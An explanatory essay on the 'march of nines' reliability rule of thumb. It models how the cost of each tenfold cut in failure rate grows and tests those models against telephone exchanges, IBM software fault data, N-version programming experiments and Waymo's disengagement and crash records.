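# The March of Nines: What Each Further Step in Reliability Costs

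## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The march of nines is a rule of thumb about how much work it takes to make a technical system reliable. Engineers count reliability in nines, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% of the time two, and 99.9% of the time three. Under the rule, each nine takes about as much work as the one before it, so a system that looks finished in a demonstration may still have most of its development ahead. Engineers use the rule to explain why driverless cars took so long to arrive, and some AI researchers use it to predict that automating other work will be slow too.

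The version of the claim that people now quote comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and estimates that it advanced by two or three nines in that time. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that a demo that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "Every single nine is the same amount of work." Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, got him a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy thought the product was very close, but it still took a long time, and in 2025 he said self-driving was nowhere near done.

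A ride like that is weak evidence. A car that fails on one ride in ten still gives a faultless ride nine times out of ten, and a car that fails on one ride in a million gives one nearly every time, so a passenger can't tell from a single faultless trip which car they are in.

Karpathy applies the rule only to jobs where failure does a lot of damage. He includes serious software, because one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He exempts "vibe coding", casual programming in which someone lets a model write the code and little depends on the result.

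### Where the idea comes from

The phrase is older than the interview. *The March of Nines*, an essay on the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, describes it as long common in high tech, where makers of silicon wafers struggle to add nines to the purity of their crystals and web hosts boast of five nines of uptime.

Programmers have had a similar joke since at least September 1985, when Jon Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column of readers' maxims, printed one from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs. It says that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. The total is 180% because the joke is about late projects. Bentley called it the "Rule of Credibility", but the hackers' dictionary entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* notes that the name never caught on. Cargill was describing the time it takes to write code,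 though, and a fully written program can still fail often.

Tesla applied the idea to cars, without using the phrase, in *Correction to article* (December 2015), a reply to a news story about a hacker who had built his own self-driving car. The company called it relatively easy to get a machine learning system 99% correct and vastly harder to get it 99.9999% correct. Sacha Arnoud, Waymo's head of perception, said in a 2018 lecture at MIT, *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*, that "when you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go". More recently, people have applied the claim to AI coding agents. In *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?*, Jim Nielsen (2026) quotes the blogger Jason Gorman, who says that getting from 90% to 99% is as hard as getting to 90% was, and that getting to 99.9% is as hard again.

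These people make different claims, which would lead to very different forecasts. Karpathy and Gorman describe equal steps. Arnoud went on to say that 90% of the technology takes only 10% of the time, which means the rest takes nine times as long. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* treats his remark as a variant of Cargill's joke, although Cargill splits the time evenly. Kelly reports workplace folklore that each nine takes the same effort as the last, and also that each takes ten times as much, and does not choose between them.

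### Counting in nines

The failure rate is the share of attempts, miles or hours in which a system fails. The number of nines, n, is its logarithm with the sign flipped:

n = −log10(failure rate)

Adding one to n means cutting the failure rate tenfold.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million attempts | Downtime per year, for a continuous service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
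| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 3.7 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 32 seconds |

The number of nines need not be whole. A system that works half the time has 0.3 of a nine. Nielsen compares the scale to earthquake magnitudes and gives the example of a GitHub service with 98.31% uptime. That is about 1.8 nines, or 12 hours of trouble in a month.

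### Constant, rising and falling cost

E stands for the total effort spent on a system so far, whether in labour, money, data, computing power or testing. The claim has three versions.

Under constant cost, every nine takes the same effort c:

failure rate = 10^(−E/c)

Taken literally, Karpathy's words mean that a six-nines system takes six times as much work as its one-nine demo. That is a lot more work, but not hopeless. It fits badly with Tesla's 2015 statement that getting from 99% to 99.9999% is "vastly more difficult" than reaching 99%. If each nine takes the same amount of work, the last four take only twice as much as the first two, and few engineers would call that vastly more difficult.

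Under rising cost, the failure rate follows a power law, a relation in which multiplying effort by a fixed factor divides the failure rate by a fixed factor:

failure rate = k × E^(−a)

Here k and a are constants that depend on the system. Each further nine now multiplies total effort by 10^(1/a), which is a factor of 10 when a = 1 and a factor of 100 when a = 0.5. Kelly's harsher piece of folklore corresponds to roughly a = 1. So does Arnoud's split, if we count the 90% that came quickly as the first nine and the rest as the second.

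Under falling cost, a new method makes the later nines cheaper. If a team spends E1 at a cost of c1 per nine and then switches to a method with a lower cost c2, it ends up with

n = E1/c1 + (E − E1)/c2

Kelly agrees that each nine needs a new method, but argues on The Technium that this is why nines take so much effort. A team cannot reach the next nine by doing more of what already works, and has to reorganize or invent something. Both effects could be real, since inventing the method takes a lot of effort but the nines after it may take little. Patel's objections to Karpathy tend to support the view that the effort falls. One of them is that today's models already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build.

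The versions of the claim are easy to confuse. Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion and that full autonomy will take about as much again. Under constant cost, that follows only if Waymo has as many nines left to gain as it has already gained. If he means that the next nine alone will cost as much as everything before it, then total effort doubles with each nine, which is a mild form of rising cost (a = 3.3). The second nine costs the same as the first under both readings, but the third costs the same again under constant cost and twice as much under doubling. So even if 99% was as hard to reach as 90%, that doesn't show which reading is right.

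Which version holds depends partly on the long tail, the many rare situations or faults that together cause most of the failures left after engineers have fixed the common ones. In another maxim from Bentley's column, Marc Donner of IBM estimated that 80% of his bugs were syntax errors. Of the remainder, 80% were trivial errors of logic, and 80% of the rest were pointer errors (mistakes about where data sits in memory). The last 0.8% were hard. Clearing each of the three easier classes in turn removes 80% of the remaining bugs, which adds 0.7 of a nine if every bug causes failures equally often. If each of those classes took the same effort to clear, the effort per nine was constant across them.

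Suppose the tail is fatter, so that the second most common fault occurs a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. After a team has fixed the K most common faults, the remaining failure rate is roughly proportional to 1/K. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes ten times as many fixes. This is rising cost with a = 1, even though no single fix has become harder.

In practice, fixes often do get harder. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research told Bentley that finding and fixing a bug takes three times as much effort in system test as at the developer's desk, and ten times as much in the field as in system test. These are rules of thumb, and Bentley advised readers to take every saying in his column with a grain of salt. But they suggest that fixes get harder as reliability improves, because the bugs that survive longest are found last.

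### From effort to calendar time

These formulas don't include time. To calculate how long each nine will take from the effort it requires, we also need to know how fast effort grows, and it can grow very fast in a field that attracts money.

Suppose total effort doubles every d months, so that after t months E = E0 × 2^(t/d), where E0 is the effort at the start. Put that into the power law and take logarithms:

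n = constant + a × log10(2) × t/d

Since log10(2) is about 0.301, n goes up by one every 3.32 × d/a months. The nines therefore arrive at a constant interval even though costs rise steeply.

If a = 0.5 and effort doubles yearly, each nine takes 3.32 × 1/0.5 = 6.6 years and multiplies total effort by 100. An engineer on such a project would see the nines come at even intervals and could honestly report that each took the same amount of work, while whoever funds the project would see the hundredfold increases. Karpathy's constant work and Arnoud's advice to "10x your team size" could therefore both be fair descriptions of the same industry.

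| Version | If yearly spending stays flat | If total effort keeps doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant cost | Every nine takes the same time | Nines arrive faster and faster |
| Rising cost | Each nine takes 10^(1/a) times as long as the last | Every nine takes the same time |
| Falling cost | Nines speed up after the new method | Nines speed up even more than at constant cost |

A steady pace during a boom is therefore evidence for rising cost, though most people probably wouldn't read it that way. If cost is rising, the pace also depends on the budget continuing to grow. In the example with a = 0.5, suppose the budget stays at its latest level. The team's total effort to date equals about 1.4 years of that budget, and the next nine requires another 99 times that total, which would take about 143 years. If each nine cost the same, a flat budget would keep the pace unchanged.

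### What a fair test has to fix

Telling the versions apart requires the failure rate at three or more points, the total effort spent to reach each, and some assurance that these figures are comparable across points. The last requirement is the hardest to meet.

Testing the claim starts with defining a failure. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, listed the options for the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Elon Musk*: the probability of a crash, an injury, a permanent injury or a death. According to The Technium, human drivers cause an injury about once in a million miles and a death about once in 100 million. They therefore have six nines of reliability per mile if a failure means an injury, and eight if it means a death.

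Scores also depend on the unit. Measuring reliability per ten-mile trip instead of per mile lowers every score by about one nine. As long as failures are rare, all scores shift together, so the work needed to go from the fourth nine to the fifth stays the same. The first nine is more sensitive to the unit. A car that succeeds on 90% of ten-mile trips succeeds on about 99% of miles, so one team's first nine can be another team's second. Comparisons among later nines are therefore safer than comparisons with "the work it took to reach 90%", which depend on what Karpathy's demo does 90% of the time, and he did not say.

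The number of nines also depends on the range of situations a system faces. Tesla contrasted a limited demo on a known stretch of road with debugging a system over millions of miles of widely differing roads. With the same software, a team can gain a nine by keeping to easy streets or lose one by opening in a new city. Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs gave Bentley the general rule that each new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs. The measured nines understate progress if the range widens while the failure rate falls, and overstate it if the range narrows.

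We also need to specify the kind of effort, because different kinds can grow at very different rates. By Musk's count, about 400,000 Teslas with the relevant cameras and sensors were on the road in 2019, sending back data as a by-product of car sales. Such a company could collect ten times the data for each nine while its engineering staff barely grew. The effort per nine would then be rising if measured in data, but might look constant if measured in salaries.

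A system may reach a given number of nines before anyone can demonstrate it. If a system runs N times without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Demonstrating six nines therefore takes about 3 million attempts without a failure, and demonstrating eight takes about 300 million. *Achieve full march of the 9s in 2026?*, a post on a Motley Fool investors' forum, says the required test miles grow more than tenfold per nine, but at a fixed level of confidence they grow exactly tenfold.

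So the cost of proof rises with a = 1 whatever happens to the cost of engineering. Suppose engineering costs $100 million per nine and a test mile costs $1. Proving six nines per mile then costs $3 million, or 3% of the engineering bill for that nine. Proving eight nines costs $300 million, three times the engineering bill for that nine, and proving nine nines costs $3 billion. Musk told Fridman that deaths are too few to give statistically significant results but that crashes are common enough to measure. Crashes are a sensible place to start, but extending the results to deaths requires assuming that a machine's crashes are fatal about as often as a person's.

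## Telephone exchanges and mainframe software

Engineers were counting nines long before anyone tried to automate driving, and two older industries left good records of how they gained them. Designers of telephone exchanges gained the hardware nines easily, because they could install two of everything. Each nine in IBM's mainframe software required far more use of the software than the one before, because most faults were so rare that a single customer might never encounter them.

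### Two hours in forty years

For decades AT&T expected each of its telephone switches to be out of order for no more than two hours in 40 years, according to Kuhn (1997). That is three minutes a year, or 5.7 minutes in every million. The target was slightly stricter than five nines, which allows 5.3 minutes a year.

Its electronic exchanges, known as ESS (Electronic Switching Systems), also had to meet a target of mishandling no more than 0.01% of calls, as Toy explains in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (1978). The same machine therefore needed four nines for calls and more than five for minutes of service. The service target was the hard one, because one central processor ran each exchange, and a single broken component in it could cut off everybody the exchange served.

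### Installing two of everything

The designers' answer was redundancy. Suppose a processor works 99% of the time and an identical one takes over whenever it fails. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, so the pair works 99.99% of the time. More generally, if each of k independent units has n nines and any one of them can do the whole job, then

nines of the system = k × n

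Each added unit with n nines of reliability brings another n nines, so every further nine costs the same. That cost is half a unit with 99% units and a third of a unit with 99.9% units.

Quick repairs help too. Say each processor fails λ times an hour and a repair takes 1/μ hours on average. One or other of the pair fails at a rate of 2λ, and the chance that the survivor also fails before the repair is finished is about λ/μ. The pair therefore goes down at a rate of 2λ²/μ, and

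mean time to failure = μ / (2λ²)

Toy gives this formula for the simplest exchanges. If each processor fails every 1,000 hours and takes two hours to repair, the pair lasts 250,000 hours on average, or about 28 years. Halving the failure rate of each processor quadruples that time, and halving the repair time doubles it.

To shorten repair time on their first electronic exchange, at Morris, Illinois, Bell's engineers inserted more than 50,000 faults and recorded the symptoms of each. They printed the symptoms in a manual so that a technician could look up which circuit boards to suspect.

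The No. 1 ESS, which served big cities, had so many components that a plain pair of processors would have missed the target. Its designers split the processor into six parts and duplicated each one, so the exchange could run on any of 64 combinations. If the six parts fail equally often, each pair of parts goes down 1/36 as often as a pair of whole processors would. With six such pairs, the exchange goes down a sixth as often, a gain of 0.8 of a nine from much the same hardware. However, the extra combinations made it harder to write the software that had to find a working combination.

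### When both units fail together

All of this assumes that the units fail independently. Suppose instead that 10% of a 99% unit's failures are common-cause failures, which hit both units at once (a power cut, say, or a design error they share). Both units are then down for

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

of the time, and the pair works 99.89% of the time instead of 99.99%. Adding a third unit raises that to 99.90%, and a fourth does almost nothing. If a share β of failures is common-cause, redundancy can never add more than −log10(β) nines, however many units the buyer installs. The limit is one nine when β is 10% and two when β is 1%. To go further, engineers have to find the shared causes and remove them, and there is no reason to expect a constant price for that.

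Field data from the exchanges suggest that shared causes soon dominated. Before Bell had much data, its engineers usually attributed all downtime to hardware. They found that processor hardware accounted for only 20% of it, and software errors for another 15%. The largest share, 35%, came from failed recovery, when the exchange did not detect a fault or could not assemble a working system around it. The remaining 30% came from staff mistakes, such as pulling a circuit board out of the working processor while repairing the other one. Perfect hardware would have cut downtime by a fifth, a gain of 0.1 of a nine.

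Progress on the other 80% was slower. The No. 1 ESS had many outages when it entered service in 1965. Toy writes that only field experience could eliminate their causes, and that the outage rate fell over a decade as the designs and the maintenance staff improved.

By the 1990s, about half the software in a telephone switch was there to detect and correct errors. Kuhn studied every outage that telephone companies reported to the US regulator between April 1992 and March 1994, all of which affected more than 30,000 customers. Software errors caused only 2% of the downtime, measured in customer-minutes. But complicated recovery software can itself make many parts of a system fail together. In 1990, AT&T's network failed nationwide because of how its systems exchanged information about one failed switch.

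Kuhn puts the whole network's availability above 99.999%, but that is hard to reconcile with his own table, where outages total about 17 billion customer-minutes over two years. That is 33 minutes a year for each of some 260 million Americans, or 4.2 nines. Excluding network overloads, which he treats as expected, lowers the downtime to 18 minutes a year, still more than three times what five nines allows. The network was very reliable, but whether it reached five nines seems to depend on which failures one counts.

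Overloads caused 44% of the downtime. Kuhn thinks that a network with more capacity could have avoided most of this downtime, but that the industry had settled on a balance between reliability and cost that its customers would accept. Eliminating overloads would have added a quarter of a nine.

People today accept, and pay for, online services that are much less reliable. When Nielsen looked at the status pages of GitHub and of Anthropic's Claude in September 2026, the figures included 99.72%, 99.09% and 98.98%. At those rates, two nines or a little more, a service has between 25 and 89 hours of trouble a year, which is roughly 500 to 1,800 times AT&T's allowance for a switch. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a status page may count partial trouble as well as complete outages.

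### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicating a processor does not protect against software errors, because two copies of a program fail on the same input. In 1978 computer scientists proposed a solution called N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Extra nines would then be as cheap in software as in hardware, with each version costing about as much as the first.

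Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million.

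Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times, a figure calculated from the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. Joint failures were therefore ten times as common as expected, which amounts to losing one nine. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

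The loss varied a lot between pairs. Version 20 failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases where version 8 failed, so using it as a backup for version 8 would have gained nothing. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, against the 11 expected if their failures were independent, so pairing them would have given nearly the full benefit predicted by theory.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes that many people would make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half the faults appeared in two or more programs, and students who had never met made the same ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that the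 shared faults are the ones that survive debugging.

These programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Most were written by people with less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a system built this way may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that the method fails. Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. However, agents built on the same model also tend to fail together, according to Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026).

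### Five-thousand-year bugs

If duplication does little for software, programmers must find and fix the faults. Edward Adams of IBM studied how much this achieves, using the design errors that customers reported in IBM software from 1975 to 1980. He estimated how often each fault would make the software fail. According to Ladkin's (2005) summary, a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of running. IBM learned of such faults only because so many customers were running the same code.

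Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, print Adams's figures for nine IBM products, which show nearly the same pattern in all nine. Faults in the two rarest classes, which show up about every 1,580 and every 5,000 years, made up 62% of the total but caused 3% of the failures a typical user would see. Faults in the two most frequent classes, which show up every 1.6 and every 5 years, made up 1.4% of the total and caused 54% of the failures.

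A long tail like this has a predictable effect on the cost of a nine. Suppose programmers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes λ failures a year goes unnoticed for T years with probability e^(−λT), so the failure rate still left after T years is the sum of

λ × e^(−λT)

over all the original faults. Faults much more frequent than once in T years have almost certainly gone by then, and much rarer ones barely contribute. Most of what remains comes from faults that show up about once in T years. If every tenfold band of λ contains the same number of faults, m, the sum works out at

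failure rate ≈ m / (2.3 × T)

Each additional nine then requires ten times as much use. If we measure effort by time in use, this is rising cost with a = 1.

Each fault contributes most to the failure rate when λ is 1/T, where its contribution is 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.72. So N faults can leave a failure rate of at most N/(eT), whatever their individual rates. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived this bound in *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction*. It depends on three assumptions, which Bishop (2002) lists in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*: programmers fix each fault immediately, their fixes don't affect the other faults, and customers keep using the software in the same way.

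Here is the result of putting Adams's average figures into the sum, for a product that starts with 100 faults.

| Years of use | Faults fixed so far | Failures per year of use | Bishop and Bloomfield's upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 | none |
| 10 | 5 | 0.32 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 0.020 | 0.037 |

The failure rate falls by a factor of three between 10 and 100 years, and by a factor of five between 100 and 1,000 years. Each nine therefore takes more than ten times as much use, because the rarer classes in Adams's data contain more faults than the common ones. From 10 to 1,000 years the figures fit a power law with a ≈ 0.6, so each nine takes about 46 times as much use. The failure rate can't keep falling this slowly for long, because by 1,000 years it is within a factor of two of an upper bound that falls as 1/T.

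In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research suggesting that fault rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the bound becomes less pessimistic under this distribution, since there would be fewer and fewer faults in the very rarest bands.

The years in the table are years of use summed over all customers. A product with 1,000 customers accumulates 1,000 years of use in one calendar year, so fast-growing sales, like growing budgets, can keep adding nines at a steady pace.

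Hardware testers use a similar curve, the growth model named after the engineer James Duane. They run a prototype and fix its faults as they appear, and the model assumes that the number of failures so far grows as T^(1−α), where T is the total test time. SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* shows that the current failure rate is then always 1 − α times the average rate so far. Both rates fall as T^(−α), which is the same power law with α in place of a. If α is 0.5, each further nine takes 100 times as much total test time. The model doesn't explain why failure rates follow this curve, but a long tail of fault rates would.

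Whether each further nine takes more effort also depends on how effort is measured. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) reanalyses an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan in which programmers removed bugs one at a time from six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. Each program's results fitted a curve in which every fix divides the failure rate by its own constant factor. For this program the factor was about four, so a nine took 1.6 fixes. For the others, a nine took between 0.6 and 4.2 fixes.

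By this measure, each nine takes the same number of fixes. But the next bug appears only after about 1/p runs, where p is the current failure rate, so the testing needed to find it grows tenfold with each nine. The evidence for a constant number of fixes is thin, since it comes from a handful of bugs in each of six programs. In the IBM figures, the number of fixes per nine rose from about 11 at the start of the table to about 50 by the end.

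Fixes can also cause failures. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced failures to their origin and found that most came from an earlier attempt to fix something else. For code that had already run for some hundreds of months, he advised typical users to wait, in most cases, for a fault to cause trouble before installing the correction.

Cobb and Mills think programmers should avoid putting faults in to begin with. In their method, Cleanroom engineering, programmers check each piece of a program by logical argument and never run it. Separate testers then run the software on random samples of expected use. These samples are most likely to expose the faults users would meet most often, and Cobb and Mills calculate from Adams's figures that this kind of testing improves reliability 21 times as effectively as trying every path through the code. They say the method makes software cheaper to write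 as well as more reliable. One of their examples is the software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, whose developers used some of these ideas. It had 63,000 lines and millions of users, and in more than six years nobody had reported a failure. But Cobb and Mills were promoting the method and chose the examples, and typewriter software has to handle far fewer situations than mainframe software.

### One failure in a billion hours

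Even when a program has no faults left, buyers need evidence that it is reliable, and the amount of testing this takes can be calculated. A system that fails at a rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of getting through n trials without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3, so n trials without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. The trials can be calls, hours or, for driverless cars, test miles.

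Software that lives depend on has traditionally had to meet targets as strict as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a flight of one to ten hours, according to Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 computers about 340 years. For a target ten times as strict, one in a billion per ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of the system would run for 114 years, on average, before one failed, though budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

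They also consider whether a tester could get round this by running the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that rarely receives inputs. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing is enough. But a flight controller takes in ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't help much either. If the curve for Nagel and Skrivan's program held all the way to the target, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

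That leaves redundancy, which relies on the assumption Knight and Leveson tested, that different versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and each runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority goes wrong in a given hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about one in 100, according to Butler and Finelli. Testing can't narrow that range far enough. Suppose instead that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. The tester might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent, and would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

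Ladkin puts the practical limit of statistical testing at faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation. Failures from Adams's 5,000-year bugs are more than 400 times rarer. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, even though it acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

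AT&T had an easier problem, because it could measure its exchanges in service. By 1978 more than 1,000 No. 1 ESS exchanges were running. At three minutes of downtime each a year, they would have been down for a total of about 50 hours, enough to measure. No prototype could have provided that evidence before the first exchange opened, so customers had to put up with early outages while AT&T collected the data. Such outages are tolerable because, as Kuhn points out, a brief failure in one part of the telephone network has little effect on the rest, while a failure of a few seconds in some flight-control software can destroy the aircraft.

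## Waymo: from the first demonstrations to driverless service

A driverless car company has much less room than AT&T had to learn from failures in service. It needs most of its nines, and some evidence that it has them, before it removes the driver. Waymo's car could give a faultless ride in 2014, but the company did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. In November 2026, California barred its cars from the state's freeways.

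### Thirty years of good demonstrations

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving demos go back to the 1980s, citing a Carnegie Mellon University van that drove itself on roads in 1986. In 1995 two researchers from the same university crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the distance. They steered for the other 56 miles or so of the roughly 2,800-mile trip. Measured by distance, the minivan's steering reached 1.7 nines, but the researchers worked the accelerator and brake themselves.

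DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile desert course, and the best entrant got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The leader's distance without failure had risen about eighteenfold in 19 months, a gain of 1.25 nines. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through a mock town with other traffic.

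Google started its project in 2009, with several of the racers on the team. Its first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the driver intervening, and it managed this in 2010. But the team could repeat a route until a run succeeded. A car that fails once every 100 miles on average completes a 100-mile route 37% of the time, so it would need only about 27 attempts to complete all ten.

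Karpathy's faultless ride around Palo Alto came about four years later. Google's first filing with California, which covers a period that began in September 2014, gives an idea of how reliable such a car was. The cars had one reportable disengagement (when a human test driver takes over) every 1,244 miles. At that rate, about 98% of 20-mile rides would have gone without one. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo now operates have an injury crash only about once every 265,000 miles.

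In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, on a short ride through Austin with nobody else in the car. The project became the company Waymo in December 2016, and the next year it began running cars without test drivers in the suburbs of Phoenix. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

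### Miles per disengagement

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements since 2014. A disengagement is counted when the system detects a failure and hands over control, or when the driver has to take over for safety. Most filings cover the 12 months to the end of November, but the first covered 14 months.

Waymo (2016) gives the figures for the first two years, and Waymo (2019) gives those for 2018. The later figures come from accounts of the state's data by Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, techyes, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness* and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives 76 disengagements per million miles for the best manufacturer in 2019. It doesn't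 name the manufacturer, but its figure for 2016 is exactly Waymo's.

| Filing year | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Nines per mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 341 | 1,244 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 124 | 5,128 | 3.7 |
| 2017 | 63 | 5,596 | 3.7 |
| 2018 | about 110 | 11,017 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | about 110 | 13,200 | 4.1 |
| 2020 | 21 | 29,945 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 292 | 7,900 | 3.9 |
| 2023 | 212 | 17,311 | 4.2 |
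| 2025 | 174 | 19,234 | 4.3 |

The time per nine depends heavily on the years chosen. From 2015 to 2020, the rate fell by a factor of 24, or 1.4 nines, which is 3.6 years per nine. The time per nine is 8.4 years if measured from 2015 to 2025, and nearly 16 years if measured from 2016 to 2025. A straight line fitted to all nine data points gives about 11 years.

None of these numbers is very trustworthy. Most of the first year's improvement, for instance, came from one kind of disengagement. Waymo's filing shows that handovers after a detected failure fell by 89% per mile, while takeovers by the driver for safety fell by only 19%. Detected failures include broken wires between the main and backup computers and odd GPS readings, and Waymo sets the thresholds for detecting them. The drivers' takeovers are closer to what a passenger would call a failure, and if they kept falling by 19% a year,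 each nine would take 11 years.

Waymo also decides which takeovers to report. In 2016 its cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times, mostly for routine reasons. To pick out the takeovers that mattered for safety, engineers replayed them in a simulator and predicted what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. If the cars switched out 10,000 times in all, counting another 1% of those events would have nearly doubled the reported total of 124. However, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's own research, counts any event in which the automated mode switches off as a disengagement.

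The causes of Waymo's disengagements shifted between 2016 and 2017, although the overall rate hardly changed. According to the breakdowns in Waymo's filing and in The Robot Report, disengagements caused by software faults fell from 80 to 26 per million miles, while those caused by perception errors rose from 31 to 45 and those caused by hardware faults from none to 37. That is what one would expect if fixing the common faults exposed rarer ones. But 2017 had only 63 disengagements, and Waymo was moving much of its testing to Phoenix, so the shift may have other causes.

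The early miles were also easier. In 2016 the great majority were on ordinary streets in and around Mountain View, a quiet suburb. In 2021 Waymo raised its test mileage from about 630,000 to 2.3 million, and the disengagement rate almost quadrupled, a loss of 0.6 of a nine. IDTechEx suspects the cause was San Francisco's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. According to techyes, Waymo blamed a newly introduced vehicle. Under either explanation, the software could have improved that year even though the disengagement rate rose.

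Chance also affects the yearly figures. Waymo had only 21 disengagements in 2020, its best year, and a count that small is consistent with a true average anywhere between 20,000 and 48,000 miles per disengagement.

The filings probably understate Waymo's progress in later years. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report disengagements from commercial service. Once Waymo trusts its cars enough to offer rides in a district, the miles from those rides are left out of the filings, which then mostly cover tests of new software, new vehicles and new places.

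Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The Robot Report notes that each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement. In 2025 Amazon's Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure, based on 20 disengagements. In 2020 General Motors' Cruise came within 5% of Waymo's figure. Three years later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped its driverless operations. Waymo and Cruise were both criticizing the measure by 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

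California is now replacing its disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records the industry's complaint that companies would over-report routine handovers. The new reports will cover system failures, hard braking, cars that get stuck and traffic violations, and will include miles driven in commercial service. They should provide better data, but the series will have to start over.

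### Injury crashes

Crashes are a better measure, because a company has less say in what counts as one. In 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its estimate for human drivers in the same places is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Its rate was also 82% lower for crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death.

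These rates equal 6.2 nines per mile for Waymo and 5.4 for human drivers. After 17 years of development, Waymo is three-quarters of a nine more reliable than the average driver. The human rate covers only city streets and includes an allowance for unreported crashes, which partly explains why it is nearly four times the one in a million quoted by The Technium.

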